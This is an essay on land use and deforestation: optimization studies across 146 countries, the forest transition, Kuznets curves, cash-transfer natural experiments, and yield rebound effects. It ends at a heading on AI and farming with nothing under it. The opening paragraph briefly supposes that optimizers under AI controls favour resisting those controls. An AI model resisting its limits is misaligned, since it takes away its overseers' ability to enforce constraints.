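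*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) applies similar reasoning to limits on AI systems. If a control rules out some high-scoring actions, optimization favours ways of resisting the control. A well-chosen weight in the objective avoids this problem. An optimizer with the objective ln(x) + 0.25 ln(y) gains nothing by clearing more forest than it has chosen to clear, so nobody has to stop it. A limit works only while somebody enforces it, and governments vary in how well they enforce limits.

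### Optimizing the land of 146 countries

*Landscape efficiency frontiers for biodiversity, climate mitigation and net economic value* (Polasky et al., *Science*, June 2026) did a calculation like this for real land, with nature among the goals. It divided each of 146 countries into units of about 8,000 hectares and considered thirteen scenarios for each unit, including restoring natural vegetation, farming existing fields more intensively, and expanding crops, pasture or timber onto all suitable land. For every scenario it estimated biodiversity, the effect on greenhouse gases and net economic value, which is the value of crops, livestock and timber minus the cost of changing the land's use.

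The study's published code then draws random weights for the three goals and picks the scenario with the highest weighted total for each unit. Repeating this with many sets of weights traces out a country's efficiency frontier, the outcomes at which it can't do better on one goal without doing worse on another. Each total is a simple sum, like x + 0.9y, but picking the highest doesn't usually give everything to one goal because land varies. The same weights can favour forest on a hillside full of rare species and wheat on a fertile plain. The researchers also closed strictly protected areas to crops, grazing and forestry, according to the study's input data.

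Most countries were well inside their frontiers. Across all 146 countries, better land use could raise net economic value by more than $350 billion a year, or over 80%, without loss to biodiversity or the climate. Alternatively, it could store or avoid greenhouse gases equivalent to more than 200 billion tons of carbon dioxide without loss to the other goals. *Better land use and management could improve biodiversity, climate and economic development* (Tasoff 2026) reports that the average country could almost double its economic or its environmental performance without sacrificing the other. Japan and Haiti have used up similarly large fractions of their natural wealth, but Japan gets close to the maximum economic return from its land, while Haiti gets far less.

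So an optimizer that counts nature can often increase both nature and income. A country can avoid the tradeoff between protecting nature and growing its economy only while it has waste to eliminate. The tradeoff returns at the frontier, where no waste is left, so a World Wildlife Fund scientist went too far in concluding that it "is false". In *Sustainable landscape efficiency frontiers and current performance*, a figure from the study, the greenest outcomes often have a negative net economic value, because converting the land costs more than it produces. *Nature's Frontiers* (Damania, Polasky and colleagues, 2023), an earlier World Bank report using the same approach, also warns that efficient use may not be sustainable, since an efficient fleet can fish a stock to extinction.

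If AI makes land use much more efficient, countries could reach their frontiers sooner, and the choice of goals would then matter more. The $350 billion is the most that countries could gain while keeping biodiversity and climate benefits at or above their current levels. Without that condition, and with all the weight on economic value, the same program could clear any suitable land outside the strictly protected areas.

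Even with nature included, the study's objective is a proxy. Its biodiversity index uses range maps for amphibians, birds, mammals and reptiles, along with measures such as forest intactness and ecoregion rarity. It has no range maps for insects, and the objective has no term for sacred groves or old villages, so a planner who followed the results exactly would have no reason to spare them where they were in the way. The economic side covers only farming and forestry, but energy needs land too. *Balancing land use for conservation, agriculture, and renewable energy* (2026) estimates that uncoordinated development for food and renewable energy could threaten nearly a million square kilometres of high-priority conservation land, and that planning them together would reduce the damage.

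Polasky and colleagues also left out effects on rivers and lakes, which more irrigation and fertilizer could harm, and people's preference for getting benefits sooner. They did not model who would carry out the plan, either. They calculated as if one planner chose for a whole country, but each owner decides about their own land and receives only a small part of the national gain. A farmer whose fields go back to forest under the plan loses her income unless somebody pays her. Rafael Schmitt, one of the study's authors, told Tasoff that "nobody expects that countries will reconfigure their entire landscapes". He hopes to study the decisions that left some countries much closer to their frontiers than others.

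## The historical record: natural land as countries grow richer

The amount of forest in Denmark and France resulted from separate choices that landowners, tenants and officials made over centuries, not from a central plan. In both countries forest shrank for most of that time and then began to grow again. Other countries have since gone through the same change, which the geographer Alexander Mather described in 1992 as the forest transition.

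### How forests came back

Mather and Needle (1998), in *The forest transition*, explain the shift from forest loss to regrowth by what farmers learn about their land. A growing population needs more food, so farmers clear hillsides as well as valleys. Over many harvests, they learn which fields are poor and concentrate their work on the good ones. Trees then seed themselves on the abandoned slopes, or people plant them.

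*Whither the Forest Transition?* (Rudel, Meyfroidt and colleagues, 2019) adds two pressures from outside the farm. Industrial jobs drew poor tenants away from infertile upland fields. In the nineteenth century, settlers ploughed the plains of Canada, the United States, Russia, Australia and Argentina, and their cheap grain left many small farmers in Europe's hills unable to earn a living.

This account doesn't require anyone to care about forests. Governments sometimes acted to restore them, but mostly for practical reasons. France in 1860 and Switzerland in 1876 passed laws to restore mountain forests because officials blamed floods on clearing upstream. Britain began paying landowners to plant trees after the First World War, when submarine attacks had made it risky to rely on imported timber to prop up its coal mines. These policies explicitly protected forests, but only for their instrumental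 value, so a cheaper way to prevent floods or support mine roofs would have removed the reason for protecting forests.

Forest that grows back on neglected farmland can disappear again. After the Soviet bloc collapsed, farms in eastern Europe lost their subsidies, and trees spread over prime fields as well as poor ones. When the economies recovered, farmers began farming some of that land again.

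### The Kuznets curve for deforestation

Economists reached a similar idea by studying income. In 1955 Simon Kuznets described how inequality rises and then falls as a country develops. In 1991 Gene Grossman and Alan Krueger found the same shape for environmental damage, and economists named it the environmental Kuznets curve. For forests, damage is usually measured as the rate of deforestation, so a country that used to clear 2% of its forest a year and now clears 0.5% is past the peak of its curve but still losing forest. The forest transition comes only when regrowth exceeds clearing.

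Statistical support for the curve is patchy. Choumert, Combes Motel and Dakpo (2012), in *The environmental Kuznets curve for deforestation*, gathered 631 estimates from 71 studies and found the curve in about a third of the estimates. The share fell to 17% when they required significance at the 1% level instead of 10%. Their journal version, *Is the Environmental Kuznets Curve for deforestation a threatened theory?* (2013), covers 547 estimates and finds that support weakened after about 2001. It didn't clearly confirm critics' claim that the early support came from poor statistics, but it did find that models which let neighbouring countries influence each other were less likely to produce the curve.

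Tandetzki et al. (2022), in *An evidence and gap map of the environmental Kuznets curve*, reviewed 46 articles on the curve and the forest transition. Fifteen support the idea they tested, twelve don't, seventeen have mixed results and two give no verdict. The review also notes that the meta-analysis found the curve less often in studies that accounted for trade, which is a first hint that some countries' success depends on what they import.

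These articles probably disagree partly because they cover only about 25 years on average, while a country can take a century or more to go from clearing to regrowth. Researchers with short records have to compare poor countries with rich ones and infer how a single country would change as it grew richer. The inference fails if poor countries today face different prices, technologies and trading partners from those Denmark faced in 1800.

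On a smaller scale, greater wealth can be associated with more clearing. Busch and Ferretti-Gallon (2023), in *What Drives and Stops Deforestation, Reforestation, and Forest Degradation?*, combined 320 studies that relate clearing to the features of particular locations, and found less deforestation in poorer places. Busch explains in a press release, Bennett's *How to best halt and reverse deforestation?* (2023), that richer people can buy machines or hire workers to clear trees. This is compatible with a national curve, since a country can clear less overall as people leave farming while its richer rural districts still clear more than its poorer ones. But it counts against the idea that people stop cutting down forests once they are rich enough to care about them.

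### Land use since 1780

Taylor and Rising (2021) assembled a much longer record in *Tipping point dynamics in global land use*. They combined maps of past land use with data on protected areas, population and national income for every decade from 1780 to 2010. The maps divide the world into cells about 55 kilometres across.

For most of the period after 1850, the world lost natural land at an accelerating rate. Around 1960, the total area of natural land stopped falling and began to recover slightly. Farmland peaked in about 1960 in the richest third of countries and in about 2000 in the middle third. The poorest third were still adding farmland in 2010, though much more slowly than before 1960.

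Taylor and Rising then used a regression to estimate how the share of cropland in a cell changes with its country's average income. Cropland expands at a slowing rate as poor countries get richer, then shrinks as their GDP per person rises above about $5,000 in 2011 dollars. The loss of natural land peaks at about the same income. They found the same pattern in data from before 1945, after 1945 and after 1965, and in every region except the combined region of Europe and the Middle East.

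They suggest that farm policy explains the exception. The European Union pays an average of $358 a year per hectare of farmland, 48% more than the United States, and some Middle Eastern governments subsidize farmers and irrigation to secure their food supply. But in their comparison of countries, cropland had grown least or shrunk in those that supported farming most. They say this may be because governments use subsidies to slow a decline that is already under way. That is plausible, but the explanation is incomplete, because Europe is where Mather first described the forest transition.

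Another difficulty with the regression is that income changes how people use land, but clearing land for farms also raises income. Taylor and Rising control for this feedback as well as they can, though natural experiments can test the effect of income more directly.

Their second method treats land and income as one system. A hidden Markov model assumes that each cell is in one of several states, such as unsettled, early settlement, pasture or densely populated. The researchers estimate from the data what the states look like and how likely a cell is to move from each state to another within a decade.

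In Taylor and Rising's model of land use alone, which has eleven states, about 10% of cells enter a pasture state or one just before it, and 79% of those never leave. When they add income, the model has sixteen states, and land use becomes less fixed as countries grow richer. Half of the states in the rich group are more likely to gain natural or protected land than to lose it, compared with only one state in each of the poor and middle groups. When they run both versions forward in time, the version with income loses natural land faster at first but eventually reverses the loss, while the version without income never does.

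It is harder to explain why the reversal happens. Average corn yields rose by 84% between 1960 and 2010, but Taylor and Rising found little relation between a country's yield growth and the change in its crop area. They conclude that changes in cropland can't explain the whole reversal, and attribute much of it to a move away from pasture and the growth of protected areas.

This is the best sign in the long record that explicit protection mattered, but it is hard to tell how much. Drawing a park boundary around a remote forest can reclassify natural land as protected without saving any trees. Taylor and Rising count natural and protected land together when they measure the reversal, so relabelling can't have produced it, but it could have exaggerated the role of parks. They also did not measure the quality of protection, and they acknowledge that some of these areas may be "paper parks" where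 nobody enforces the rules. Evaluations that compare parks with similar land outside them are better evidence of how well parks protect land.

The data have other limits. A cell at the equator covers about 300,000 hectares, so it could lose old forest in one corner, gain scrub on abandoned fields in another, and show no change. Farmland that reverts to trees or grass doesn't necessarily recover its former species. *Forest transitions* (Kull et al., 2017) reports that the increase in tree cover in highland Madagascar consists of exotic species. The series also ends in 2010, after several years of falling deforestation in the Amazon. By 2021 the Amazon was again losing more than 10,000 square kilometres of forest a year.

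### More food from less land

Taylor and Rising expected pressure on natural land to ease as more countries passed $5,000 per person. A newer projection suggests that the world could lose a great deal of land before then. Polasky, Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Reversing the great degradation of nature*, a different paper from the optimization study that Polasky also led, estimated how much cropland each country will need by 2100. Their model rests on an accounting identity:

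Cropland = (crops used per person × population × adjustment for trade) ÷ yield

Crops used per person include animal feed, biofuel and waste. The adjustment for trade is above one for net exporters and below one for net importers. If a country's population grows by 50% and each person uses 20% more crops, the country needs 80% more crops in total. If its yields also double and its trade stays in balance, it can grow them on 10% less land.

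Since 1961, the population of low-income countries has roughly quadrupled, their cereal yields have hardly changed, and their cropland has almost doubled. In high-income countries, yields rose faster than demand, and cropland shrank even though people ate more grain-fed meat and turned more crops into fuel. If these trends continue, the world's 1,560 million hectares of cropland will grow by about 1,270 million hectares, or 81%, by 2100. Poorer countries would clear far more land for farming than richer countries would abandon.

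| Scenario | Change in world cropland by 2100, in million hectares |
|---|---|
| Business as usual | +1,270 |
| Richer countries use fewer crops per person | +507 |
| Business as usual, with crops grown where yields are highest | +211 |
| Faster development in poorer countries | −513 |

Faster development makes people in poorer countries eat more and better, which on its own would push cropland well above the business-as-usual figure, but a smaller world population and higher yields outweigh this effect. World population in 2100 is 6.3 billion instead of 10.7 billion, which alone would cut the demand for crops by about 41%. In countries with incomes below $8,100 per person, yields at least double between 2018 and 2050, unless they reach a ceiling set by soil and climate. Polasky and colleagues find that population and yields contribute about equally by 2100.

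Both effects are assumptions about what development brings. The lower population figure comes from a forecast in which countries quickly meet the United Nations' development goals, which include schooling for girls and access to contraception. A country that grew rich from oil without providing these might not see births fall as far. The precedent for doubling yields is better, but narrow. Bangladesh, Bhutan, Cambodia, Laos and Vietnam more than doubled their cereal yields between 1986 and 2018, but Polasky and colleagues concede that other poor countries may not match them.

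Higher yields also save less land than the identity implies, because cheaper crops encourage people to use more of them. Polasky and colleagues estimate from records for 1961 to 2016 that 60 to 80% of a yield increase goes to meeting extra demand and only 20 to 40% to reducing cropland. Causal studies of new crop varieties can show when this rebound effect cancels the land saving.

*A Global Systems Perspective on Food Demand, Deforestation and Agricultural Sustainability* (2025) reaches a different conclusion about demand. In its model, forest area grows only if people cut about 40% of the projected excess demand for food by 2100, especially for meat. Supply-side measures often lead farmers to clear more land, but these measures include organic farming and keeping fewer animals per hectare, which usually reduce output per hectare. Doubling yields in Africa, as in the other model, raises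 it, so the two models' results conflict less than they appear to.

The identity doesn't measure how much anyone values nature. Cropland shrinks in the hopeful scenario because there are fewer people to feed and each field produces more, and the model doesn't specify whether the spare land becomes forest, pasture or a solar field. The population effect also depends on people having fewer children as they get richer. This doesn't apply to machines, so an economy in which they did most of the work could keep adding workers that need land for energy and buildings. It could also raise crop yields a great deal, which would again reduce the cropland needed.

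### Clearing land abroad

A country can also reduce its farmland and spare its own natural land by importing goods whose production clears land abroad, which is called displacement. The European forest transition already involved some displacement, since competition from grain grown on newly ploughed prairie and steppe drove farmers off the hills.

*Global biodiversity loss from outsourced deforestation* (2025), by the Princeton researchers Alex Wiebe and David Wilcove, measures the recent effect on wildlife. They combined satellite images of forests with data on trade and species' ranges to estimate how much deforestation between 2001 and 2015 served consumers in 24 developed countries, and how much range forest vertebrates lost as a result. According to EcoWatch, these countries' imports of crops and timber caused over 13% of the worldwide range loss for these species. On average, the countries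 did 15 times as much damage abroad as at home.

The second figure is an average that a few countries can pull up. A country that cut down most of its forest centuries ago has little left to destroy at home, so even modest imports give it a very high ratio. Six of the 24 countries did not do more damage abroad than at home. The first figure also leaves nearly 87% of the losses to other causes, including consumption in the countries where the forests stood. Critics in *Nature* have argued the estimates are too high and could mislead policymakers, and the journal published *Reply to: Overestimating outsourced biodiversity loss may misguide policy* in April 2026.

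Trade also matters in other estimates, though how much depends on the product. *Global Human Consumption Threatens Key Biodiversity Areas* attributes about a third of potential vertebrate losses and a quarter of plant losses in those areas to international trade. The share is larger for oil crops such as soybeans. *Oil crop supply chains drive rising global biodiversity loss* estimates that 54% of their damage in 2020 fell outside the region that consumed them. The figure was 86% for North America, 79% for the European Union and 77% for China.

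Taylor and Rising tested for displacement, meaning that rich countries had simply moved their farming abroad. If they had, those that gave up the most cropland should have increased their food imports the most, but Taylor and Rising found no such pattern. Their result and Wiebe and Wilcove's can both be right. Taylor and Rising counted only cereals and oilseeds, so their test leaves out timber, beef and coffee. They also measured the growth of imports, while Wiebe and Wilcove measured harm to species, and a small shipment from a rainforest can do more harm than a large one from Kansas. Displacement therefore doesn't seem to explain most of the cropland that rich countries gave up, but it does seem to seriously weaken any claim that they stopped destroying habitat.

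Moving farm production can help wildlife if it moves to places with fewer species. In research described by the University of Vermont, researchers considered what would happen if a large area of Brazilian soybean farms went back to nature. Farmers in Argentina and the United States would grow more soybeans, but Brazil has so many species that the gains there would be around five times as large as the harm elsewhere. Over the past century, however, forest clearing has mostly shifted toward places with more species. According to *Below the canopy*, more than a hundred years ago most clearing took place in temperate forests, while the main frontiers are now in the tropics, whose forests hold over half of the world's land species.

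### The last countries to grow rich

The first countries to go through the forest transition, the shift from losing forest to regaining it, had very little forest left when they did. Forest covered 4% of Denmark and 5% of Scotland at the turning point, compared with 17% of China, 21% of India and 29% of Vietnam. Rudel and colleagues call the three Asian countries latecomers and argue that they benefited from the earlier countries' experience. Asian officials knew what had happened to countries that stripped their hills of trees, and used state planting programmes to bring forest back sooner.

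Stephen Clare, writing in Works in Progress, compared countries' incomes in 2013 with their stage in the forest transition. He found that every country above $25,000 per person had reached the final stage, except Australia and Equatorial Guinea, and concluded that "rich countries don't deforest". But the final stage includes countries that still lose up to 0.2% of their forest each year, and a country losing forest at 0.2% a year would lose 18% in a century.

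The latecomers also had help from food imports, which the last countries to develop may not get. China's cropland stopped expanding after the 1990s partly because the country imported more food, including soybeans from Brazil. Not every country can be a net importer, so the last ones to grow rich can't all save their forests by buying food from poorer countries.

The last countries to grow richer will have no poorer countries to buy from, but they could buy from richer ones, which tend to have higher yields. In the projection by Polasky and colleagues, growing crops wherever yields are highest cuts the business-as-usual expansion from 1,270 million hectares to 211 million. Poorer countries have good reasons to hesitate. Agriculture employed 59.6% of their workers in 2018, compared with 3.1% in richer countries, and exporters feed their own people first in a shortage. If AI replaced farm workers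 or made trade more dependable, it would change how much those reasons matter. Raising their own yields is the safer option for the last countries, and it doesn't depend on trade.

The world as a whole still loses more forest than it gains. The *Global Forest Resources Assessment 2025*, from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, estimates that forest covers 4.14 billion hectares, about 32% of all land. People cleared 10.9 million hectares a year between 2015 and 2025, down from 17.6 million in the 1990s. New forest offset much of this, so the net loss was about 4.1 million hectares a year, compared with 10.7 million in the 1990s. Rudel and colleagues cite a satellite study that found the world's tree cover increased between 1982 and 2016, but tree cover is a looser measure that can include orchards and trees on farms. The slowdown in forest loss fits the idea that each country follows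 its own curve, but a world total can't show how much of the improvement came from growth and how much from policy.

### Why the timing of the turn matters

Forest area can recover after the turn, but species that died out before it can't. Ecologists often estimate that the number of species an area supports is proportional to the area raised to the power of about 0.25. By this rule, a once fully forested country that turns with 5% of its forest left can support about 47% of its original forest species, while one that turns with 29% left can support about 73%. If the first country later doubles its forest, it can support about 56%, but the missing species return only if they survived somewhere else. Many of Denmark's forest birds also lived in Germany or Sweden, whereas a frog species that lives only in one tropical valley can't return once it dies out there.

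Some of this loss doesn't show up in net figures. In many countries farmers abandon old fields while others clear new ones, so cropland can stay constant as habitat disappears. Polasky and colleagues note that, in the short to medium term, the harm from clearing natural land far exceeds the benefit of retiring the same amount of cropland. In Princeton University's *Trading Extinction?*, Wilcove says extinction rates have been falling in recent decades but may soon rise steeply as tropical countries export more crops and timber.

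Faster growth could bring the turn sooner, but whether it would save more forest depends on what determines the rate of clearing. Suppose a hypothetical country starts with an income of $1,000 per person, reaches the turn at $5,000, and clears 1% of its remaining natural land each year until then. If income per person grows 3% a year, the country reaches the turn after 54 years with 58% of its natural land left. At 30% growth, it reaches the turn after about six years with 94% left.

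If clearing instead depends on income, because money buys the roads and machines, the country clears just as much land on the way to $5,000, only faster. Population growth fits the first case, since it adds people over time. Taylor and Rising's curve fits the second better, because it ties cropland to income and kept roughly the same shape in periods with very different growth rates. If the second case holds, a boom would save little forest before the turning point.

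## Natural experiments: what higher incomes and higher yields do to forests

Comparing countries can't settle whether income itself changes how much forest people clear. Stephen Clare argued in Works in Progress that rich countries don't deforest because richer citizens care more about conservation and because higher productivity lets an economy grow without clearing more land. But the same pattern could appear even if neither reason were true. For example, honest courts might help a country grow rich and also keep illegal loggers out of its forests, in which case extra income alone would not reduce deforestation.

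A natural experiment can get around this problem. Researchers look for something that raised incomes or yields in some places but not others, for reasons unrelated to forests, such as a cutoff in the rules of a welfare programme or the steepness of a river. If the places were otherwise alike, the higher incomes or yields probably caused any later difference in their forests.

### Cash payments in Mexico and Indonesia

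In 1997 the Mexican government began paying poor rural families who kept their children in school and took them for health checks. The programme, later called Oportunidades, reached about four million households and raised their incomes by about a third. *The Ecological Footprint of Poverty Alleviation* (Alix-Garcia, McIntosh and colleagues, 2013) used the programme's eligibility rule to measure how the payments affected forests. Officials had scored every village on poverty, and villages poorer than a cutoff could enrol. Villages just above and just below the cutoff were almost equally poor, but those on the poorer side were far more likely to get payments.

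Satellite images showed how much forest 58,587 villages cleared between 2000 and 2003. Villages just on the richer side of the cutoff cleared an average of about 0.03% of their area, compared with nearly 0.08% for those just on the poorer side. Alix-Garcia and colleagues estimate that the payments raised a village's chance of clearing any forest by 1.8 to 3.8 percentage points, from a base of 4.9%. They call this nearly a doubling, but that is true only at the top of the range. Among villages that cleared some forest, the payments increased the area cleared by 15 to 33%. Some of these estimates are significant only at the 10% level, but two checks support them. Forest cover did not jump at the cutoff in 1994, before the programme existed, and deforestation did not jump at the false cutoffs the researchers tried.

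The Mexican data also show how a Kuznets curve can mislead. Across all villages, deforestation was highest in the moderately poor ones and lower in both the poorest and the better off. Yet the villages that received extra income cleared more, even though the cutoff lay on the better-off side of this peak, where the curve predicts that extra income reduces clearing.

The most likely explanation is that people changed their diets. In the programme's first years, the government randomly chose 320 of 506 villages to start early. The payments led families there to eat beef on 29% more days and drink milk on 23% more days. Both foods take a lot of land to produce. The families who received money didn't keep noticeably more cattle, but their wealthier neighbours in the areas with the fewest roads owned about 12% more cows.

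Roads also affect how much of the damage a study can detect. Suppose the payments make each village demand food from 10 extra hectares. If a village has no road out, farmers clear all 10 hectares nearby. If it shares a market with nine other villages, farmers clear about one hectare around each of the ten, and comparing paid with unpaid villages shows a difference of only one hectare. If a market contains n villages, the comparison shows only 1/n of the full effect. Alix-Garcia and colleagues found a clear increase in deforestation only in the third of villages with the fewest roads, but families ate more beef and milk everywhere. The total effect on forests was therefore probably larger than they could measure.

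Indonesia began a similar programme, known as PKH, in 2007. The economists Paul Ferraro and Rhita Simorangkir used its gradual rollout to study 7,468 forested villages between 2008 and 2012. According to Mongabay (2020), they found that the programme reduced the loss of forest cover by an average of 30%, and nearly half of the reduction was in primary forest. Ferraro said the effect was about as large as those of national parks and of payments for protecting the environment, although PKH had no conditions concerning trees.

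Here the money seems to have worked as insurance. *How giving cash to poor families may also save trees in Indonesia* (Sever, 2020) reports Ferraro's explanation that farmers often respond to late rains by clearing land to plant more rice. A family with a guaranteed payment can use cash to make up for a poor harvest. The results fit this explanation, since the programme saved the most forest in years when the rains came late and in villages with good access to markets.

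Jonah Busch, an environmental economist who took part in neither study, told Sever that both results could be right. Extra income lets people eat more land-intensive food, which leads to clearing, but it also gets them through bad years without clearing. The first effect is probably weaker in Indonesia because, as Simorangkir pointed out, the country imports most of its beef and has no ranching industry on the Latin American scale. The size of the payments may matter too. PKH provided 15 to 20% of recipients' consumption, which might be enough to cover a failed harvest without changing what a family eats in a normal year. Simorangkir also thinks her study's stricter statistical tests may explain part of the difference.

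The Mexican analysis of roads is a reason for some caution about the Indonesian figure. A family that buys rice instead of clearing land to grow it may be buying rice grown on newly cleared land in another district. The 30% is therefore better evidence about the forest near the villages than about Indonesia's forest as a whole.

It is also unclear how long the savings last. Ferraro and Simorangkir calculated that the avoided carbon emissions could be worth up to ten times the programme's cost if villagers never cleared the forest they had spared, but only about as much as the cost if they cleared it as soon as the payments ended. The payments removed a reason to clear forest, but there is no sign that they made anyone want to keep it. Most recipients were still poor by the standards of rich countries, so neither programme shows what people do with forests once they have plenty.

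### Forests that grow because people want wood

Higher incomes can also increase demand for forest products. In *Economic Growth and the Rise of Forests* (2002), Foster and Rosenzweig argue that this demand is why India's forests recovered. They combined household surveys with satellite images of the land around roughly 250 villages. Forest covered just over 10% of this land in 1971 and more than 24% in 1999, while India's population and incomes grew.

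In their explanation, landowners devote more land to trees when people want more firewood, furniture and paper, just as farmers plant more wheat when people want more bread. India had high tariffs on imported timber, and imports supplied less than 1% of the wood it used, so its own forests had to meet the demand. Wood consumption grew by 2.8% a year between 1961 and 1999. Firewood also became more expensive relative to other goods. If forests had spread for some other reason, such as a conservation campaign, the extra supply should have made firewood cheaper. The villages where household spending on fuel rose the most also gained the most forest.

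Foster and Rosenzweig considered whether Indians had come to care more about forests as they grew richer. If that were why growth helps forests, forests should grow with income whether or not a country imports its wood. They compared income and forest growth in 58 developing countries between 1980 and 1995. Among the 23 that traded little, an extra 10 percentage points of income growth went with about 2.6 percentage points more forest growth. Among the 35 that traded more, there was no clear relationship.

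This is a clever test of whether a preference for forests emerges with wealth, and the result counts against it, at least at the incomes these countries had reached. But it compares only a few countries, with the usual weaknesses. The village evidence also has a gap, because villages whose incomes grew faster didn't gain noticeably more forest. Foster and Rosenzweig suggest that much of the extra demand was for paper and furniture, which could be made from wood grown anywhere in India.

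If Foster and Rosenzweig are right, the familiar advice to save trees by recycling paper is wrong, because recycling reduces the demand for wood and so gives landowners less reason to grow trees. But the trees grown to meet that demand may not be the ones people wanted to save. Foster and Rosenzweig cite a report that the state of Uttar Pradesh lost more than half of its natural forest to eucalyptus plantations between 1960 and 1990. Eucalyptus grows faster than natural forest, and a satellite can record the plantations as forest.

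Demand for wood can also strip a forest if nobody controls who cuts it. In the 1980s India began giving villagers a share of the proceeds from timber in public forests, so they would lose money if others plundered the trees. In a 2003 Brown University press release, Foster said that India had set the stage for this growth by "carefully structuring its policies". Those policies helped forests by making trees profitable rather than by forbidding people to cut them.

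Tourism depends more on keeping the original forest. *Deforestation* (Costa, Hsiao and colleagues, 2025), a review of research by economists, describes the first randomised trial of promoting ecotourism, in Colombia. Deforestation fell around the tourist sites, and employment rose.

India's new forests, like those France restored to prevent floods, are safe only while people need them. Foster and Rosenzweig's reasoning implies that if AI made electricity and synthetic building materials so cheap that Indians stopped buying wood, landowners would convert some of the new forest to other uses.

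### Land sparing and rebound

Higher crop yields seem to have reduced India's forests, even though the forests recovered overall during the green revolution, when new seed varieties greatly increased harvests. Foster and Rosenzweig estimated the effect of yields by comparing regions that benefited at different times, since improved wheat and rice varieties arrived in different years and some regions suit one crop better than the other. They estimate that when crop productivity rose by 50%, the forested area around a village fell by about 55% and the share of land under cultivation rose by about 32%, holding wages and household incomes constant. Better seeds made farmland more profitable, so villagers wanted more of it.

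The Borlaug hypothesis, named after the plant breeder Norman Borlaug, is that higher yields spare natural land because farmers can grow the same amount of food on fewer fields. The Jevons paradox is that using a resource more efficiently can increase its total use. It is named after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would lead Britain to burn more coal. For farmland, the paradox would mean that higher yields increase the total area farmed.

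The outcome depends on the price elasticity of demand, e, which is the percentage by which people buy more of something when its price falls by one percent. Suppose that a country grows all its own food and sells none abroad, and that yields rise by x%. Each tonne now needs about x% less land. If farmers' costs fall in proportion and competition makes them pass on the saving, the price also falls by about x%. People then buy about ex% more food, so the amount of farmland changes by about

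(e − 1)x%.

If yields rise by 20% and the elasticity of demand (e) is 0.3, people buy 6% more food and farmers need about 14% less land. If e is 1.5, people buy 30% more food and farmers need about 10% more land. If e is exactly 1, the extra demand offsets the whole land saving.

The formula is an approximation that works for small gains. If yields become k times as high and the elasticity e stays the same, farmland is multiplied by k^(e − 1). The table uses this exact version, so its first row differs slightly from the figures above.

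| Increase in yields | Change in farmland if e = 0.3 | If e = 0.7 | If e = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% higher | −12% | −5% | +10% |
| Twice as high | −38% | −19% | +41% |
| Ten times as high | −80% | −50% | +216% |

The middle column is probably the most realistic for crops as a whole. Polasky and colleagues estimate that 60 to 80% of a yield increase goes to meeting extra demand, which corresponds to an elasticity of roughly 0.6 to 0.8.

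A single region that sells to the whole world, by contrast, can sell almost anything it grows without lowering the price much. Suppose world demand for soybeans has an elasticity of 0.3 and one region grows 2% of them. A 1% fall in the world price makes buyers want 0.3% more soybeans, equal to 15% of that region's output. Demand for the region's soybeans therefore has an elasticity of at least 15, and more if farmers elsewhere cut back when the price falls. Higher yields therefore give the region's farmers a strong reason to clear land. But these farmers also take customers from farmers elsewhere, who may abandon fields, so higher yields can destroy forest in the region and still spare land in the world as a whole. India's villages sold crops to one another, which may be why productivity reduced forest locally, even if the green revolution reduced the country's total need for farmland.

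### What happened when farms became more productive

Other studies of farm productivity mostly fit this account. Costa and colleagues describe a training programme in Uganda that taught small farmers better techniques and reduced deforestation by 14% in the short run. Subsidies for fertilizer and other inputs on small farms in Malawi also reduced deforestation. But in Brazil, genetically engineered soybeans sped up deforestation in the places that stood to gain most from them. The Ugandan and Malawian farmers had little access to credit, and small farmers like them often sell to local markets with limited demand. Brazil's soy growers had subsidised loans and customers around the world.

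Higher productivity sometimes saves land by changing what farmers produce. In *Electricity, Agricultural Productivity, and Deforestation*, Szerman, Assunção and colleagues (2025) studied the spread of electricity to Brazilian farms between 1960 and 2000. In 1970, 4% of farms had electricity, and by 1995 about ten times as many did. The government may have chosen to connect places that were already prospering, so simply comparing farms with and without power would be misleading. Nearly all the new power came from dams, which are cheaper to build where rivers are steep and carry plenty of water, so the researchers used these cost differences to predict where the grid would expand. They then measured how farming changed in those places.

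Electricity let farmers pump water for irrigation and dry their grain for storage, which raised crop yields but didn't make cattle grazing more productive. Most farmers couldn't borrow enough to expand both, so they put their money into crops and gave up pasture. In 2006 a typical crop farm had about five times as much machinery per hectare as a livestock farm, so the same money covered far fewer hectares of crops than of pasture. As a result, pasture shrank by more than cropland grew. A 10% increase in a county's access to electricity raised the share of its land under native vegetation by 3.9 percentage points, and the effect was still visible 25 years later.

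The overall saving is less certain. Szerman and colleagues estimate in their abstract that Brazil would have had almost twice as much deforestation between 1970 and 2000 without electrification. In their introduction, which uses figures for 1985 to 2006, they put the difference at 50%. They also cite Foster and Rosenzweig as support for land sparing, although the estimates in the Indian working paper point the other way. Electrification saved the most land where farmers had the least access to banks, so it might have done less for forests if everyone could have borrowed freely. More productive farming can also attract new farmers, which reduces the saving.

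Evidence from the tropics as a whole is less encouraging. *Agricultural productivity growth and deforestation in the tropics* relates forest loss between 2000 and 2022 to fertilizer prices, because cheaper fertilizer makes farming more productive. Deforestation tended to be lower when fertilizer prices rose faster, especially in places with access to large markets. Cheaper fertilizer would therefore probably have led to more clearing, consistent with the Jevons paradox.

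Producing more value on each hectare hasn't yet stopped farmland from expanding in poorer countries. Barbier (2025), in *Land Expansion and Green Rural Transformation in Developing Countries*, examined 122 developing countries between 2000 and 2021. The land needed for each dollar of farm output, after inflation, fell by 44% on average, but total farmland still grew by 4%. Income per person rose by 48% and population by 32%, which both increased demand. In the 21 poorest countries, where population grew by 84%, farmland expanded by 15%. We can't tell from these figures what would have happened without the productivity gains, and farmers may have raised the value of their output partly by switching to more expensive crops.

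Local studies also can't be added up to get a global effect, because trade moves farming from place to place. Using a model of world trade, Farrokhi, Kang and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Deforestation* that abolishing all tariffs on farm goods would hardly change the world's total forest area, but would move a substantial amount of forest from some countries to others. A study of one country could easily find a large gain or loss even when the global total had hardly changed.

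Much of the land that people cleared wasn't especially good for farming. *The Global Allocative Efficiency of Deforestation* (Mishra 2026) compares past clearing with what would have happened under the best possible worldwide carbon tax, assuming that each ton of carbon dioxide does $190 of damage. By this standard, 63.1% of the carbon emissions from deforestation since 1982 were inefficient, often because people cleared carbon-rich forest for land with low yields. The world could have kept much of that forest and produced only a little less food. But the people who cleared it didn't have to pay for the carbon they released, so clearing it was still worthwhile for them.

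### If AI makes farming much more productive

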